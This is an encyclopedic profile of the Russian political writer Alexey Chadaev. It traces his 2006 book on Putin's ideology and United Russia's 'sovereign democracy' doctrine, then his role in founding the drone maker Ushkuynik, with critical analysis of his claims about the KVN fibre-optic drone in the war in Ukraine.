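# Alexey Chadaev: from United Russia ideologist to drone developer and war commentator

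## Political career before the war: the Putin book, United Russia and think tanks

Alexey Chadaev is a Russian political scientist who now runs Ushkuynik, a company that makes fibre-optic drones for Russia's war in Ukraine. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva lists him in both roles on its guest page, *Алексей Чадаев*. Before the war he wrote about politics. United Russia, the ruling party that supports Vladimir Putin, promoted his 2006 book, *Putin. His Ideology*, as an exposition of the president's ideology.

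### A ruling party without a doctrine

In December 1999, shortly before Boris Yeltsin resigned as president, Putin published an article, "Russia on the Edge of the Millennium", in which he opposed the return of an official state ideology in any form. He blamed Soviet Marxism-Leninism, which had offered answers on everything from economics to personal ethics, for taking the country down a dead-end road. In *Power and Ideology*, Evans (2008) examined Putin's speeches and Chadaev's book and found that the new elite had adopted no systematic doctrine to replace Marxism-Leninism.

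The elite had concentrated power, which Evans calls "monocentrism", a term he borrows from the Russian scholar Aleksei Zudin. Yeltsin had needed to bargain with regional governors, business magnates and the media, who held power of their own, but under Putin all of them came to owe their standing to the presidency. Parties also came to depend on the state. Volgin (2016), in *Общественно-политические объединения современной России на рубеже веков*, a Moscow State University lecture course on Russian parties, describes how competition for votes gave way in the later 2000s to a system of distribution. Established parties received seats, money and even legal registration in return for this dependence, and the "party of power" took the largest share. Volgin counts United Russia among the parties of largely artificial origin.

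Volgin argues that with less political uncertainty in such a system, demand for ideologies on the electoral market fell sharply and party programmes became similar. Nearly every party wanted a strong Russia with high standing abroad and an economy that no longer depended on raw materials. They differed mostly over tactics.

United Russia could therefore win without a doctrine, but Evans points to two pressures on the Kremlin to adopt one. Putin's second term was due to end in 2008, and the prospect of a successor gave the leadership a reason to set the country's direction for the longer term. The leadership was also frightened, because protesters encouraged by Western democratisation programmes had toppled the leaders of Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and the familiar techniques for managing elections had failed to stop them. Because the Russian government called itself democratic,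 it needed an answer to foreigners who disputed this.

### Surkov's speech of February 2006

Vladislav Surkov, deputy head of the presidential administration and widely described as the leadership's main ideologist, gave that answer in a February 2006 speech to United Russia activists, titled "Sovereignty Is a Synonym for Competitiveness". He contrasted "sovereign democracy", in which Russians decide for themselves how their country develops and how fast, with "managed democracy", in which forces with ties to centres of global influence control the state from outside. Critics had been calling Putin's Russia a "managed democracy", meaning that the Kremlin managed it, so Surkov's definition also turned their phrase against them.

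In the speech, Surkov warned of "orange technologies", code for the methods Ukrainians had used to overturn a fraudulent election and force a new one. He also argued that sovereignty needs an economic base. In July 2006 he recommended Che Guevara as an inspiration to Russians, saying that Guevara had understood this.

Surkov said that a suitable ideology for the party already existed and that a number of texts set it out clearly. As Evans reads him, the most important of these were Putin's major speeches. This was important for Chadaev's project because the speeches also dealt with budgets, terrorism and foreign visits, which left a writer the job of drawing out the first principles.

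*‘Sovereign Democracy’ and the Politics of Ideology in Putin’s Russia* treats the slogan as the authorities' response to the threat of democratisation after the colour revolutions, and distinguishes three aspects of it: a social contract, a discourse that legitimated the regime, and a practice of counter-revolution. Chadaev's book fits the second. In Evans's view, the term added little of substance to what Putin had been saying for years.

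### *Putin. His Ideology*

Chadaev's book, published in Russian as *Путин. Его идеология* (2006), is a 232-page paperback from the Moscow publisher Evropa. *Sovereignty*, a similar volume reviewed by openDemocracy, combined excerpts from Putin's addresses to parliament with Surkov's February speech, interviews with Dmitry Medvedev, then a deputy prime minister and possible successor to Putin, and a dozen essays and interviews by loyal intellectuals. It aimed to define and develop sovereign democracy as the master concept of a new Kremlin ideology. Chadaev's book had a similar purpose, but he wrote it alone, and its title attributes the ideology to Putin personally. Evropa continued the theme with *Враги Путина* ("Enemies of Putin"), by Danilin, Kryshtal and Polyakov (2007), and *Сумма идеологии* ("The Sum of Ideology"), on the worldview of the Russian elite (2008).

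By 2006, there was plenty of material for a doctrine based on Putin's ideas: his article of December 1999, the 2000 interview book *First Person*, and his annual addresses to parliament. Evans cites two passages of Chadaev's book, one on sovereignty and one on the economy. Both can be compared with what Putin had said in such texts.

In his April 2005 address, Putin said that Russia had chosen democracy by the will of its own people and would itself determine the timing and conditions of its progress. Chadaev goes much further, claiming on page 26 that the idea of "a global democratic revolution" has become a pretext for the "liquidation of sovereignty". Evans takes him to imply that the Russian leadership saw universal standards of democracy as a threat to the independence of non-Western nations and as cover for American-led Western domination.

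The doctrine comes from what Chadaev added to Putin's statement. Putin's sentence is about pace and leaves room for a common destination; he said more than once that Russia would keep to principles of democracy that hold throughout the world. Chadaev sees the appeal to common standards as the danger. A government that accepts his view can dismiss any foreign complaint about its elections, whatever its merits, as an attack on the state.

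Chadaev was not alone in this view. In July 2006 Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, wrote that democratic slogans often served as cover for intervention in other countries' affairs. That same month Putin told the American network NBC that talk of democratisation echoed the colonial powers' claims about their civilising role. Chadaev's book dates from the same year, and it is hard to say whether he anticipated these statements or wrote down what people around the Kremlin were already saying.

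In the other passage, on page 137, Chadaev stresses the need to restrict market forces and enlarge the state's role in the economy, a position close to Putin's own. Evans traces the theme to a 1999 article that Putin drew from his dissertation. Putin argued there that energy resources were Russia's main means of becoming a great economic power, and that the state should have the dominant role in managing them. He wrote that the "market euphoria" of the first reform years was giving way to a more measured approach.

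Yet Putin had also told parliament in 2003 that no country, however large or rich, could develop successfully in isolation from the rest of the world. In 2005 he cited Sergei Witte, a reforming minister of the late tsarist period, for the view that citizens, not the state, are the true creators. Evans connects only the statist theme in Putin's economic statements with Chadaev's book.

### Whose ideology?

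Chadaev's book may describe an ideology that Putin held, or it may attribute to him one that Chadaev constructed. Two passages are too little to judge a 232-page book by. A better test is whether Putin's speeches contain a system of ideas.

Putin's statements are inconsistent in several places. In November 2000 he wrote that Russia had always felt itself to be a Eurasian country, but in May 2005 he wrote in the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that the Russian people had always felt part of the great European family. He dated Russian democracy to a choice the people made at the start of the 1990s, yet elsewhere he said that Russia had passed through the same stages of democratic development as its European partners. In 2001 he assured the leaders of voluntary organisations that the authorities could not create civil society from above. Four years later he signed the law on the Public Chamber,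 a consultative body meant to represent that society. He appointed a third of its members, they picked another third, and the two groups together chose the rest.

Evans concludes that Putin wanted to combine the two positions and that the tension between them was real, although he admits that nobody can easily tell how much of the language was public relations. An author who presents such material as Putin's ideology has to decide which position counts as his. Both passages that Evans cites favor sovereignty and the state.

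The opposite view has some merit. Evans also finds themes that recur for years and support one another: harsh competition between states for markets, investment and influence, the strong state as the traditional guarantor of order in Russia, and dread of a society whose members hold different basic values. He grants these themes a recognisable internal consistency and quotes a textbook definition of ideology by the political theorist Andrew Heywood, which requires only that the ideas hang together to some degree and that people can organise political action around them. Putin's speeches may well meet this undemanding standard, and Chadaev did not have to make up the content.

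Putin's own behaviour in 2006 is fairly strong evidence for the other side. When senior officials disagreed in public over "sovereign democracy", he said in September that sovereignty and democracy describe two different phenomena, and indicated that he would stay out of the discussion. It would be odd for him to leave the central term of his own ideology for others to argue about. Most plausibly, Chadaev built a doctrine from authentic material, and its systematic form owed more to Surkov's circle and to Chadaev himself than to Putin.

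The book had a modest scholarly reception. Evans cites it alongside ministers' statements as an example of the leadership's outlook, rather than reviewing it, and puts the word "ideology" in quotation marks when he refers to it.

The dispute over whether Putinism is an ideology continued after the book. Savin, in *Why Putinism Is (Still) Not An Ideology*, argues that an ideology is like a map that shows people where politics is heading, and that Putin has long avoided providing one because uncertainty keeps his key decisions open. Savin adds that the Kremlin cannot explain the reasons and goals of its war in Ukraine. A 2022 commentary in The Moscow Times points the other way. It says that the regime once built its cult around the victory of 1945 but within a few years came to glorify war itself, and that Putin persuaded much of the public that the invasion continued the Second World War.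 The newspaper also reported that universities were to introduce compulsory lectures on ideology.

Even if the second view is right about 2022, it hardly applies to a book from 2006. The later doctrine centres on an existential war between Russian and Western civilisation, but Putin still called Russia a European nation when Chadaev was writing about him.

### From sovereign democracy to "Russian conservatism"

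United Russia planned to adopt a new programme before the end of 2006, and after Surkov's speech sovereign democracy looked likely to be at its centre. The elite then began to quarrel over the term. In July Medvedev told the magazine *Ekspert* that any qualifying word in front of "democracy" leaves a strange aftertaste. Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister, said he was categorically opposed to the term because it could lead to the denial of the separation of powers and freedom of choice. United Russia's own spokesmen disagreed in public about whether the programme would include it.

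Surkov conceded in August that sovereign democracy was only one of several concepts, and said in September that he cared about the substance, not the name. Medvedev continued to criticise the term, calling it one-sided and incomprehensible. The party kept the term in the draft programme it published in early October, but gave it less emphasis than people had expected in the spring.

Evans suspects that factions were competing to control the interpretation of Putin's legacy before 2008. If so, a book defining Putin's ideology was useful in that contest, whatever its merits as analysis. The slogan "sovereign democracy" dominated Russian political discourse from 2006 to 2008 and then lost much of its significance, according to *‘Sovereign Democracy’ and the Politics of Ideology in Putin’s Russia*.

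The party adopted its next label, "Russian Conservatism", at a congress in November 2009. A year later, Andrei Isayev, a deputy party secretary, was urging colleagues to keep it, according to *United Russia Eyes Opposition* (von Twickel, 2010). Isayev had defended sovereign democracy in 2006 as a way out of a period of national humiliation. He now argued that only conservative values could form the new patriotic generation that President Medvedev had called for.

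The party's conservatism left room for liberal views. At the same meeting Vladimir Pligin, from its liberal wing, spoke of protecting citizens' interests and of working with legal pressure groups against corruption. Officials also insisted that United Russia should treat Medvedev's latest address to the nation as its strategy document for the coming elections, although he was not a member and had been the best-known critic of the previous slogan. The party was still taking its ideas from the president's speeches, as Surkov had done in 2006, even though both the president and the doctrine had changed.

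### Experts, think tanks and Chadaev's posts

Writers like Chadaev had very few potential clients. After 2003 United Russia held a constitutional majority, the liberal parties were losing their place in parliament, and the Kremlin increasingly co-opted the remaining opposition. According to the Atlantic Council's *Thinking foreign policy in Russia*, direct personal access to the president or his administration became the only way for experts to have real influence on policy in those conditions.

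Still, more people sought that access. In a report on nationalist think tanks close to the Kremlin, Johnson and Laruelle describe how Russian leaders stopped relying on a few shadow counsellors and turned to a large network of competing experts. Many were ideologues aged about thirty with degrees in subjects like law, economics and management. In *The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant‐Garde in Russia*, Laruelle (2016) explains that think tanks occupy different ideological niches and offer "products" that the authorities can sample, make official or reject.

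Her subject is a nationalist club that began in late 2012, but the description also fits Chadaev's book quite well. United Russia tried the book out and promoted it, which was more than most political authors could hope for, but did not give it official status. The draft programme gave little prominence to the idea closest to the book, and Putin declined to take sides over that idea.

Much less is certain about Chadaev's own posts in these years. Evans mentions him only as the book's author and gives him no office. When von Twickel reported on the party's ideological line in December 2010, Isayev was speaking for it. Isayev kept the ideology brief until November 2013, when the party's leadership gave it to Sergei Zheleznyak, a deputy speaker of parliament, according to Interfax's *Ruling United Russia party replaces its disgraced ideology chief* (2013). Neither report mentions Chadaev, but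 he could still have held a lower post, since news of this kind covers the top of a party and a staff ideologist would work some way below it. The radio station's page gives only his profession and the drone company, with no party office or think tank. The firmest link between Chadaev and United Russia is therefore the 2006 book, and any account of him as one of the party's leading ideologists needs better support than his authorship of it.

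## The turn to drones: Telegram, Dronnitsa and Ushkuynik, 2022–2025

Chadaev came to drones through the volunteer networks that formed to supply the Russian army after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Soldiers quickly ran short of basic supplies and asked friends and relatives for boots, radios and shovels. Volunteers raised money on Telegram, the messaging app where much of Russia's public discussion of the war takes place. By 2023 people were calling the effort the "people's military-industrial complex". *The Strange Rise and Fall of Russia’s Crowd Sourced Defense Industry* (Bendett and Kofman, 2026) traces its history.

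Volunteer supply groups grew partly because of army paperwork. Small reconnaissance drones, civilian radios and pickup trucks were not on units' official equipment lists, so commanders could not requisition them, but volunteers could deliver them without official approval. By the autumn of 2022 some of these groups were raising 460 million roubles a month, about $6 million. In 2023 small technical teams began to build drones, using many components from China.

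### Chadaev on Telegram

Bendett and Kofman call Chadaev a key volunteer figure and quote him mostly as a critic of how the state buys weapons. They do not cover what he wrote in the first months of the war, and it is unclear when drones became his main subject. The earliest dated post they quote is about Army-2024, Russia's largest defence fair. Established manufacturers filled the main pavilions there, while the volunteers got a small corner of the park. Chadaev wrote that the "bigwigs" of the "anti-people's" military-industrial complex looked at the volunteers with disgust, as homeless garage dwellers who had caught a political trend, and that the volunteers felt much the same about them.

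He also described friends who had built a naval attack drone at their own expense, for a tenth of the price of Ukraine's Magura. They tested it in action with the help of special forces, bypassing the Defence Ministry. Through official channels, they would have had to pay for a prototype, show it to a commission, wait for trials, correct the faults and go through a second round of tests. Chadaev predicted that the state would adopt the invention after the war.

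The price comparison is his own, but the Defence Ministry largely conceded the complaint about procedure. In December 2024 the minister, Andrey Belousov, said that the ministry's traditional rules made it "extremely difficult" to give troops new technical solutions quickly. Bendett and Kofman put the normal Russian development cycle at six years or more, while Ukraine updates weapons every three months.

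In his 2006 book, Chadaev argued for a larger state role in the economy, and he does not retract that in these posts. He wanted the state to buy faster. In June 2025 he complained that inventors would not pool their resources because each cared about his own product. He thought some of them would prefer a familiar hierarchy whose leaders would hand out directives and money and deal with the ministry on everyone's behalf. Bringing inventors and officials together is political work, and that probably explains why a political writer came to run a drone centre better than any technical skill does.

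### Dronnitsa

Dronnitsa, a gathering of combat drone operators and developers, has taken place in the Novgorod region since 2022, according to Nasha Niva's *All-Russian Drone Operator Meet-up Canceled Due to Drone Attack Threat*. A drone enthusiast announced the first one in a Telegram post that Vice covered. The gathering's main aim was to form a corps of instructors in the combat use of drones, a specialty the Russian army did not yet have. Supply was also a problem because the Chinese manufacturer DJI, whose drones dominated the Russian civilian market, had stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022.

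Bendett told Vice at the time that he saw no evidence of official backing from the Defence Ministry, though he expected the results to reach the military in some form. The article does not name the enthusiast. Bendett and Kofman later described Chadaev as a co-organiser of the annual event, but this does not show that he started it.

The meeting soon outgrew its amateur beginnings. According to Bendett and Kofman, it drew more than 2,000 people and 100 technology companies in September 2025. Ushkuynik and the Coordination Centre for Assistance to Novorossiya hosted it with help from the Novgorod regional government. The organisers postponed the August 2026 meeting, citing intelligence that Ukraine was preparing to attack it with ballistic missiles (The Moscow Times, *Russian Combat Drone Forum Postponed Over Fears of Ukrainian Attack*, 2026).

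### Ushkuynik and its backers

Ushkuynik takes its name from the river raiders of medieval Novgorod. Russian register data in OpenSanctions, a database that combines company registers with sanctions lists, confirm that the centre dates from 19 September 2023. It is legally an autonomous non-profit organisation, although it appears as a company on the sanctions lists. Its official name refers to testing, the development of unmanned aircraft and protection against their illegal use, but not to mass production.

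That fits Bendett and Kofman's account that Chadaev and other volunteers launched Ushkuynik as an accelerator to help small technical start-ups find ways to work with the Defence Ministry and the government. It is less clear who paid for it at the start, since the OpenSanctions entry lists no founders and Bendett and Kofman name no investors.

Ushkuynik's ties to the state are easier to document. Switzerland imposed sanctions on it in June 2025, a few weeks after the European Union did. One reason Switzerland gave was that the centre has the Russian government's permission to unite and coordinate drone engineers and manufacturers in Veliky Novgorod. The regional government supports Dronnitsa. In June 2025, less than a year after Chadaev mocked the big firms at Army-2024, Ushkuynik signed a joint venture agreement with one of them, the rifle manufacturer Kalashnikov. Kalashnikov also owns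 the maker of the Lancet attack drone.

He had good reason to, because small teams could not produce in bulk and donations were falling. Bendett and Kofman cite one Russian count in which volunteers raised 39.1 billion roubles in 2023 and 11.8 billion in 2024. Meanwhile, Putin ordered the defence industry in late 2024 to work more closely with volunteers, and Belousov reported that the military had received more than 65 of their projects between April and December of that year. Bendett and Kofman expect that after the war most such groups will close or sell to better-connected enterprises.

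### How a fibre-optic drone works

An ordinary FPV drone receives commands and sends back its camera picture by radio. A jammer can drown out the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and hills or buildings can block it. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin cable that unwinds in flight. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* reports that the cable also reduces interference from terrain.

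But the drone can go no farther than its cable, and it has to carry the cable's weight. When Russian developers began attaching cables to the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, the Ukrainian electronic warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov noted that this would reduce its range and warhead size, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The cable can also tangle or break as it trails across the countryside. Robert Tollast, a researcher at a London defence institute, says in RUSI's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won* that units often send two or three drones on a mission, partly as backup. Production figures for such drones are therefore a poor guide to the number of targets hit.

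### The KVN and the fighting around Kursk

Ushkuynik's fibre-optic drone, "Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky" or KVN, entered service in August 2024. Yuzhny Federalny, a regional Russian news site, places its first use in the Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just invaded. Ukrainian jammers there had made Russia's usual drones "impotent", according to the Kyiv Post. Videos posted on 12 and 18 August appeared to show fibre-optic drones striking Ukrainian armoured vehicles near the village of Giri. The Kyiv Post could not confirm the videos' origin but noted that the picture was clearer than usual.

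In April 2026, Pavlo Palisa, a brigadier general and deputy head of Ukraine's presidential office, confirmed that Russia had a significant advantage in fibre-optic drones during its Kursk counteroffensive and that this partly accounted for its results (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukraine Outpaces Russia in Drone War, Deploying 30% More Strike UAVs*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had said in January that his forces were only "catching up" in this type of drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes how Russia's large-scale adoption of these drones in 2024 surprised Ukraine.

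Neither man had any reason to flatter a Russian manufacturer, so their remarks are good evidence for the technology. They are weaker evidence for the KVN, which neither man mentions there. Russian forces also fly other fibre-optic models, such as the Upyr and the Veterok, and Chadaev is the only source for the claim that the KVN is the main one in service.

Russia's lead did not last either. According to Palisa's figures for April 2026, Ukraine was flying 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one, and fibre-optic models made up 32% of Ukraine's daily use and 24% of Russia's. By these figures, Ukraine was using about 1.7 times as many fibre-optic drones as Russia.

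### Range and broken cables

In January 2025 the Russian technology site www1.ru reported that the KVN had a working range of 6 to 10 kilometres. By July the figure was 23 kilometres, but Chadaev still called the length of the cable the drone's main disadvantage. He told www1.ru that once the drones came into mass use, the targets moved back and the cable did not quite reach them. He conceded that radio-controlled drones could fly farther. The other problem he named was managing the people who use the drones.

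Both articles say that the cable breaks in no more than one or two of every ten launches. The rate is unlikely to have stayed the same while the range more than doubled, since a longer cable has more chances to snag. More likely, the site repeated an old number. Yuzhny Federalny's report of Chadaev's remarks in September 2026 says that the drone becomes less effective at longer distances because the cable may break.

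### Two billion dollars and 50,000 drones a month

Chadaev made his best-known claim about damage in July 2025, when he said that the KVN had "burned" an enormous sum in nine months. The www1.ru report puts the sum at about $2 billion but gives no vehicle count, no prices and no explanation of who confirmed the hits, so the figure rests on his word alone. It was also part of a sales pitch, since he was discussing plans to show the drone abroad and said that foreign leaders at a closed exhibition had been impressed by the amount of equipment it had destroyed. He was modest about the drone itself, saying that "a drone is a drone" and that this one was simply cheap, with a very good link and camera.

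At Dronnitsa that September he said that Ushkuynik was making more than 50,000 KVNs a month at sites in three regions of Russia, and that it had grown "by two orders of magnitude" in 2025, according to www1.ru. If he meant that monthly output had grown a hundredfold, production must have started the year at about 500 a month, a believable rate for a drone that had been in service for only a few months.

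The two claims can be roughly checked against each other. If monthly output grew by a constant percentage from 500 in January to 50,000 in September, Ushkuynik made about 20,000 drones in the first half of 2025. Damage of $2 billion would be roughly $100,000 for every drone built, including those that missed or lost their cable. Armoured vehicles can cost millions, so the damage figure is possible, but only if a good share of the drones hit something expensive.

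For the production figure, Chadaev cited statistics kept by the People's Front, which is hardly independent, since it has direct ties to the Kremlin and supplies the army itself. In early September 2025 the movement announced that Russia had delivered 1,000 Veterok fibre-optic drones to the front, which the Institute for the Study of War interpreted as part of a rush to fix a shortage. That delivery would be small if a single manufacturer was already making 50,000 a month, although the Veterok may fill a different need.

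Reports from the front that autumn also suggest that fibre-optic drones were scarcer than Chadaev's figure implies. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Russian military blogger who complained of having too few to intercept Ukraine's heavy bomber drones. A Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv area said Russian forces still relied largely on radio-controlled FPV drones, and attributed this to a lack of trained operators. Neither criticises the KVN by name. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed the figure of 50,000 drones a month, though even that many could leave gaps along such a long front.

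### The TASS interview of December 2025

In December 2025 Chadaev gave a long interview to the state news agency TASS, which published it in pieces. In *Knyaz Vandal drone is used by Russian troops as ambush drone*, he said an option added that spring let the KVN land and wait for a target. Its range had grown again, and little of the 2024 model remained except the shape of the frame. He credited the changes to failure statistics and requests from the soldiers who flew it.

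He also said that Ushkuynik had "doubled" its drone production over the past year and a half. This contradicts what he had said in September. If output had doubled to 50,000 a month, Ushkuynik would have been making 25,000 a month in the middle of 2024, before the KVN had entered service. In the same interview he spoke of going from small batches to deliveries of tens of thousands, which fits his September account much better. "Double" may be a slip, or a mistake in TASS's English text.

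Chadaev said in TASS's *Casualties among Knyaz Vandal drone operators minimal* that operator casualties were "minimal". His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Radio control requires an antenna and gives off a signal the enemy can detect, while the crew of a fibre-optic drone can stay hidden. Both armies had tried to follow the cable back to the crew, but by then so much cable covered the battlefield that the method no longer worked. But he gave no casualty figure and no comparison with the crews of other drones. He also said that Ushkuynik was still working to move operators out of the "kill zone", so at least some were still inside it.

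He was franker about naval drones. He said in TASS's *Russia has developed new unmanned watercraft* that Russia was lagging behind its adversaries in unmanned warfare at sea, months before he gave a fuller account of Russia's lag in April 2026. The Institute for the Study of War had similarly judged that autumn that the Russian command was probably trying to catch up with Ukraine's successful use of naval drones. But Chadaev was also introducing a product. He promised that new surface and underwater drones would enter the war in 2026, and a blogger close to the Kremlin had already written in September about an Ushkuynik boat with a fibre-optic link.

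In February 2026 Ushkuynik reported that it had flown a KVN from an uncrewed boat on the Black Sea in a trial to see how the cable coped with rough water and currents, according to Altair's *Testy światłowodowego bsl FPV na Morzu Czarnym* (2026).

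## Critic, manufacturer and ministerial adviser in 2026

In April 2026 Chadaev wrote on Telegram that Ukraine had regained the lead in the "small sky", the low airspace over the front where small drones operate. Others on the Russian side had already said this. Nasha Niva's *Russian war correspondents state that losses have reached an unacceptable level* cites a pro-war Telegram author who wrote much the same about the "lower sky" a month earlier. Chadaev also put numbers on the lead and blamed Russian institutions for it.

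By his account, Ukraine was using 2.5 times as many attack drones as in early winter. They flew 2.5 to 3 times as far as Russia's mass-produced fibre-optic drones, and automatic guidance helped them hit their targets.

### Numbers, range and guidance

The rise in numbers is believable. If Ukraine's total had grown 2.5 times while Russia's had not changed, the April ratio of 1.3 to one that Khomenko took from Palisa would mean that Ukraine began the winter with about half as many strike drones as Russia (1.3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.52). But Russia had raised production too, as Chadaev acknowledged, so Ukraine probably started closer to parity. Радио Свобода's *Bloomberg* (2026) cites official statistics in which the output of Russian aircraft plants in April was 117% higher than a year before, with drones making up a substantial share.

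Pro-war bloggers and military observers gave a comparable figure. According to Charter 97's *Ukraine Has Made A Breakthrough* (2026), they estimated that 10 to 12 Ukrainian FPV drones might now go after a single Russian attacker, roughly double the 4 to 6 of the previous summer. This is weak corroboration because the ratio would also rise if fewer Russians were attacking, and these bloggers belong to the same circles as Chadaev.

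Based on the KVN's range of 23 kilometres in July 2025, Ukraine's drones would reach 58 to 69 kilometres, or more, since the KVN's range had grown by December. Aleksandr Kharchenko, a reporter for the Russian state broadcaster RT, wrote that vehicles were burning more than 40 kilometres from the line of contact and that far more Ukrainian drones were hunting vehicles within 100 kilometres of it (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine tips drone war in its favor*). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) located 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones shift war's course, even Russia admits edge* (2026).

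Russia's Lancet X-51 has a similar range and warhead to the Hornet, a Ukrainian-operated drone that reaches up to 200 kilometres. But the Lancet costs about $68,000 and the Hornet about $5,000, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. Russia lacked cheap long-range drones, and Chadaev framed the problem this way when he compared Ukraine's drones with the models Russia can afford to mass-produce.

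The Hornet is also relevant to Chadaev's point about automatic guidance, in which an onboard computer recognises the target and steers towards it. According to the Kyiv Independent, the Hornet can engage targets semi-autonomously. Russia has this technology too. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator's control link, but enough computing power to run AI software that picks out targets. If Chadaev was right about guidance, Ukraine's advantage must have been that its forces used it more widely.

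The automatic guidance that Chadaev praised competes with the technology on which his own business, Ushkuynik, grew. A drone that steers itself through the last stretch of its flight can still hit its target if it loses its radio link there, and it doesn't have to carry a spool of fiber-optic cable.

### What a hit costs

Chadaev also said that about one in every seven or eight fibre-optic drones hits its target, compared with one in 50 radio-controlled drones. These rates are uncertain because the English translation of the passage is garbled.

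At those rates, a fibre-optic drone is worth buying if it costs less than about six or seven times as much as a radio-controlled one. Fibre-optic drones passed that test easily for a long time, until the price of cable rose. According to Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from around $300 to around $2,500 by May 2026, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. The table combines these prices with Chadaev's rates, assuming that a fibre-optic drone costs the same as a radio-controlled one plus the spool.

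| Type of drone | Drones for 100 hits | Price of each | Cost of 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | 5,000 | $350 | $1.75 million |
| Fibre-optic, cable at $300 | 700–800 | $650 | $0.46–0.52 million |
| Fibre-optic, cable at $2,500 | 700–800 | $2,850 | $2.0–2.3 million |

The cable made each hit more than three times cheaper at the old price, but makes it slightly more expensive at the new one. The two types break even when a spool costs about $2,000, and shorter spools cost less. Flying 5,000 drones also requires pilots, and Russia was short of them. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told Kyiv Independent that a four-month Russian drive to recruit students had reached only 16% of its target, so an army with few pilots may still prefer the expensive drone.

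It is unclear which side the price rise hurt more. Kyiv Independent argues that it hurt Russia more, because Ukraine relies far less on cable, and Euromaidan Press also reports that Ukraine is behind in fibre-optic drones. Palisa's figures suggest the opposite, since fibre-optic models make up a larger share of Ukraine's daily use than of Russia's. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) gives the same percentages, but it most likely took them from Palisa and so adds little independent support.

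Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave figures that imply a much higher success rate than Chadaev's. He reported more than 11,000 missions a day and over 150,000 verified targets in March, or about 44 hits per 100 missions. But his figures and Chadaev's probably measure different things, since one mission may use several drones, and a heavy bomber drone can drop several bombs and fly home. Syrskyi was also promoting his forces' results.

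Chadaev's rates are also hard to reconcile with his July 2025 claim that the KVN had destroyed about $2 billion worth of equipment. If Ushkuynik had built some 20,000 drones by then, a rate of one hit for every seven or eight drones gives 2,500 to 2,900 hits, and each would have had to destroy $700,000 to $800,000 worth of equipment on average. Armoured vehicles can cost that much, but supply trucks, pickups and dugouts do not.

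### Reconnaissance, supply and ground robots

Chadaev listed several Russian weaknesses, beginning with poor reconnaissance, for which there is good evidence. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said interceptor drones destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones of all kinds in March, twice as many as in February. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian interceptors have brought down thousands of mid-sized reconnaissance drones and severely hampered Russian battlefield surveillance.

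He also called Russia's ambush tactics costly, although Ushkuynik itself had been offering the KVN as an ambush drone since the spring of 2025.

His most striking figure was that up to 90% of losses happened in last-mile supply, the final stretch over which soldiers, food and ammunition reach forward positions. No independent count confirms it. The Kyiv Independent estimates that small drones cause about 80% of casualties, but does not specify where those casualties occur. Ukrainian sources agree that Russian supply was in trouble. Putiata said that Russian depots had moved from 60–80 kilometres behind the front to 100–120 kilometres or more. In *Is there a strategic breakthrough at the front?*, Gusiev describes Ukrainian forces as breaking Russia's supply system for the third time in the war, but he says that although the news is good, it is too early to celebrate.

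Ground robots could carry supplies over that last stretch instead of men. Chadaev wrote that Russia's robots were sitting in warehouses because the army had lost Starlink, the American satellite internet service, while Ukraine was using more and more of them. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, told Kyiv Independent that Russia had no comparable system and that its near-total loss of access to Starlink was game-changing. Ukraine's progress is also well documented. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that in April Ukrainian ground robots captured positions and accepted the surrender of Russian soldiers. Only Chadaev says the Russian robots are in warehouses, though the loss of Starlink would explain it.

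### Why Russia fell behind, according to Chadaev

He gave three causes: Russia had grown confident too early, procurement officials preferred proven designs, and commanders sent false reports to their superiors.

The early confidence had some basis. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of war, observed in April that Russia had appeared to be ahead barely six months earlier (*Is Ukraine winning the drone race?*, 2026). Lee doubts that Russia ever overtook Ukraine but thinks it closed the gap in 2025. Chadaev had helped encourage that confidence with his $2 billion figure and his claim that output had grown "by two orders of magnitude".

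The criticism of procurement is more contentious. Another Russian blogger, Romanov Lite, also complained of a "strict barrier" to buying new drones. Bondar, however, describes the same practice as a strength. Volunteers and civilian engineers try out designs in garages, and the state pays for mass production only once a design has worked in combat, so it benefits from many experiments without funding the failures. The Molniya followed this path, and the KVN largely did too.

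Ukraine also favours proven designs, so that preference alone cannot explain why Russia fell behind. Under a scheme that Fedorov's ministry introduced in March, 80% of funds go to drones with a record of effectiveness and 20% to innovation and testing. Russia more likely fell behind because Ukraine reserves that 20% and can find out faster whether a design works, since its brigades can order directly from a marketplace and the ministry tracks results through combat data. Chadaev's older complaint about commissions and repeated rounds of trials fits this explanation better than the one he made in April.

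Russian procurement was meanwhile becoming more centralised. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 14, 2026* (2026) reported a Russian blogger's claim that the Defence Ministry would now issue drones only to its new Unmanned Systems Forces. The blogger predicted a drone "famine" in ordinary units. ISW could not confirm the rule and expected centralisation to have both good and bad effects.

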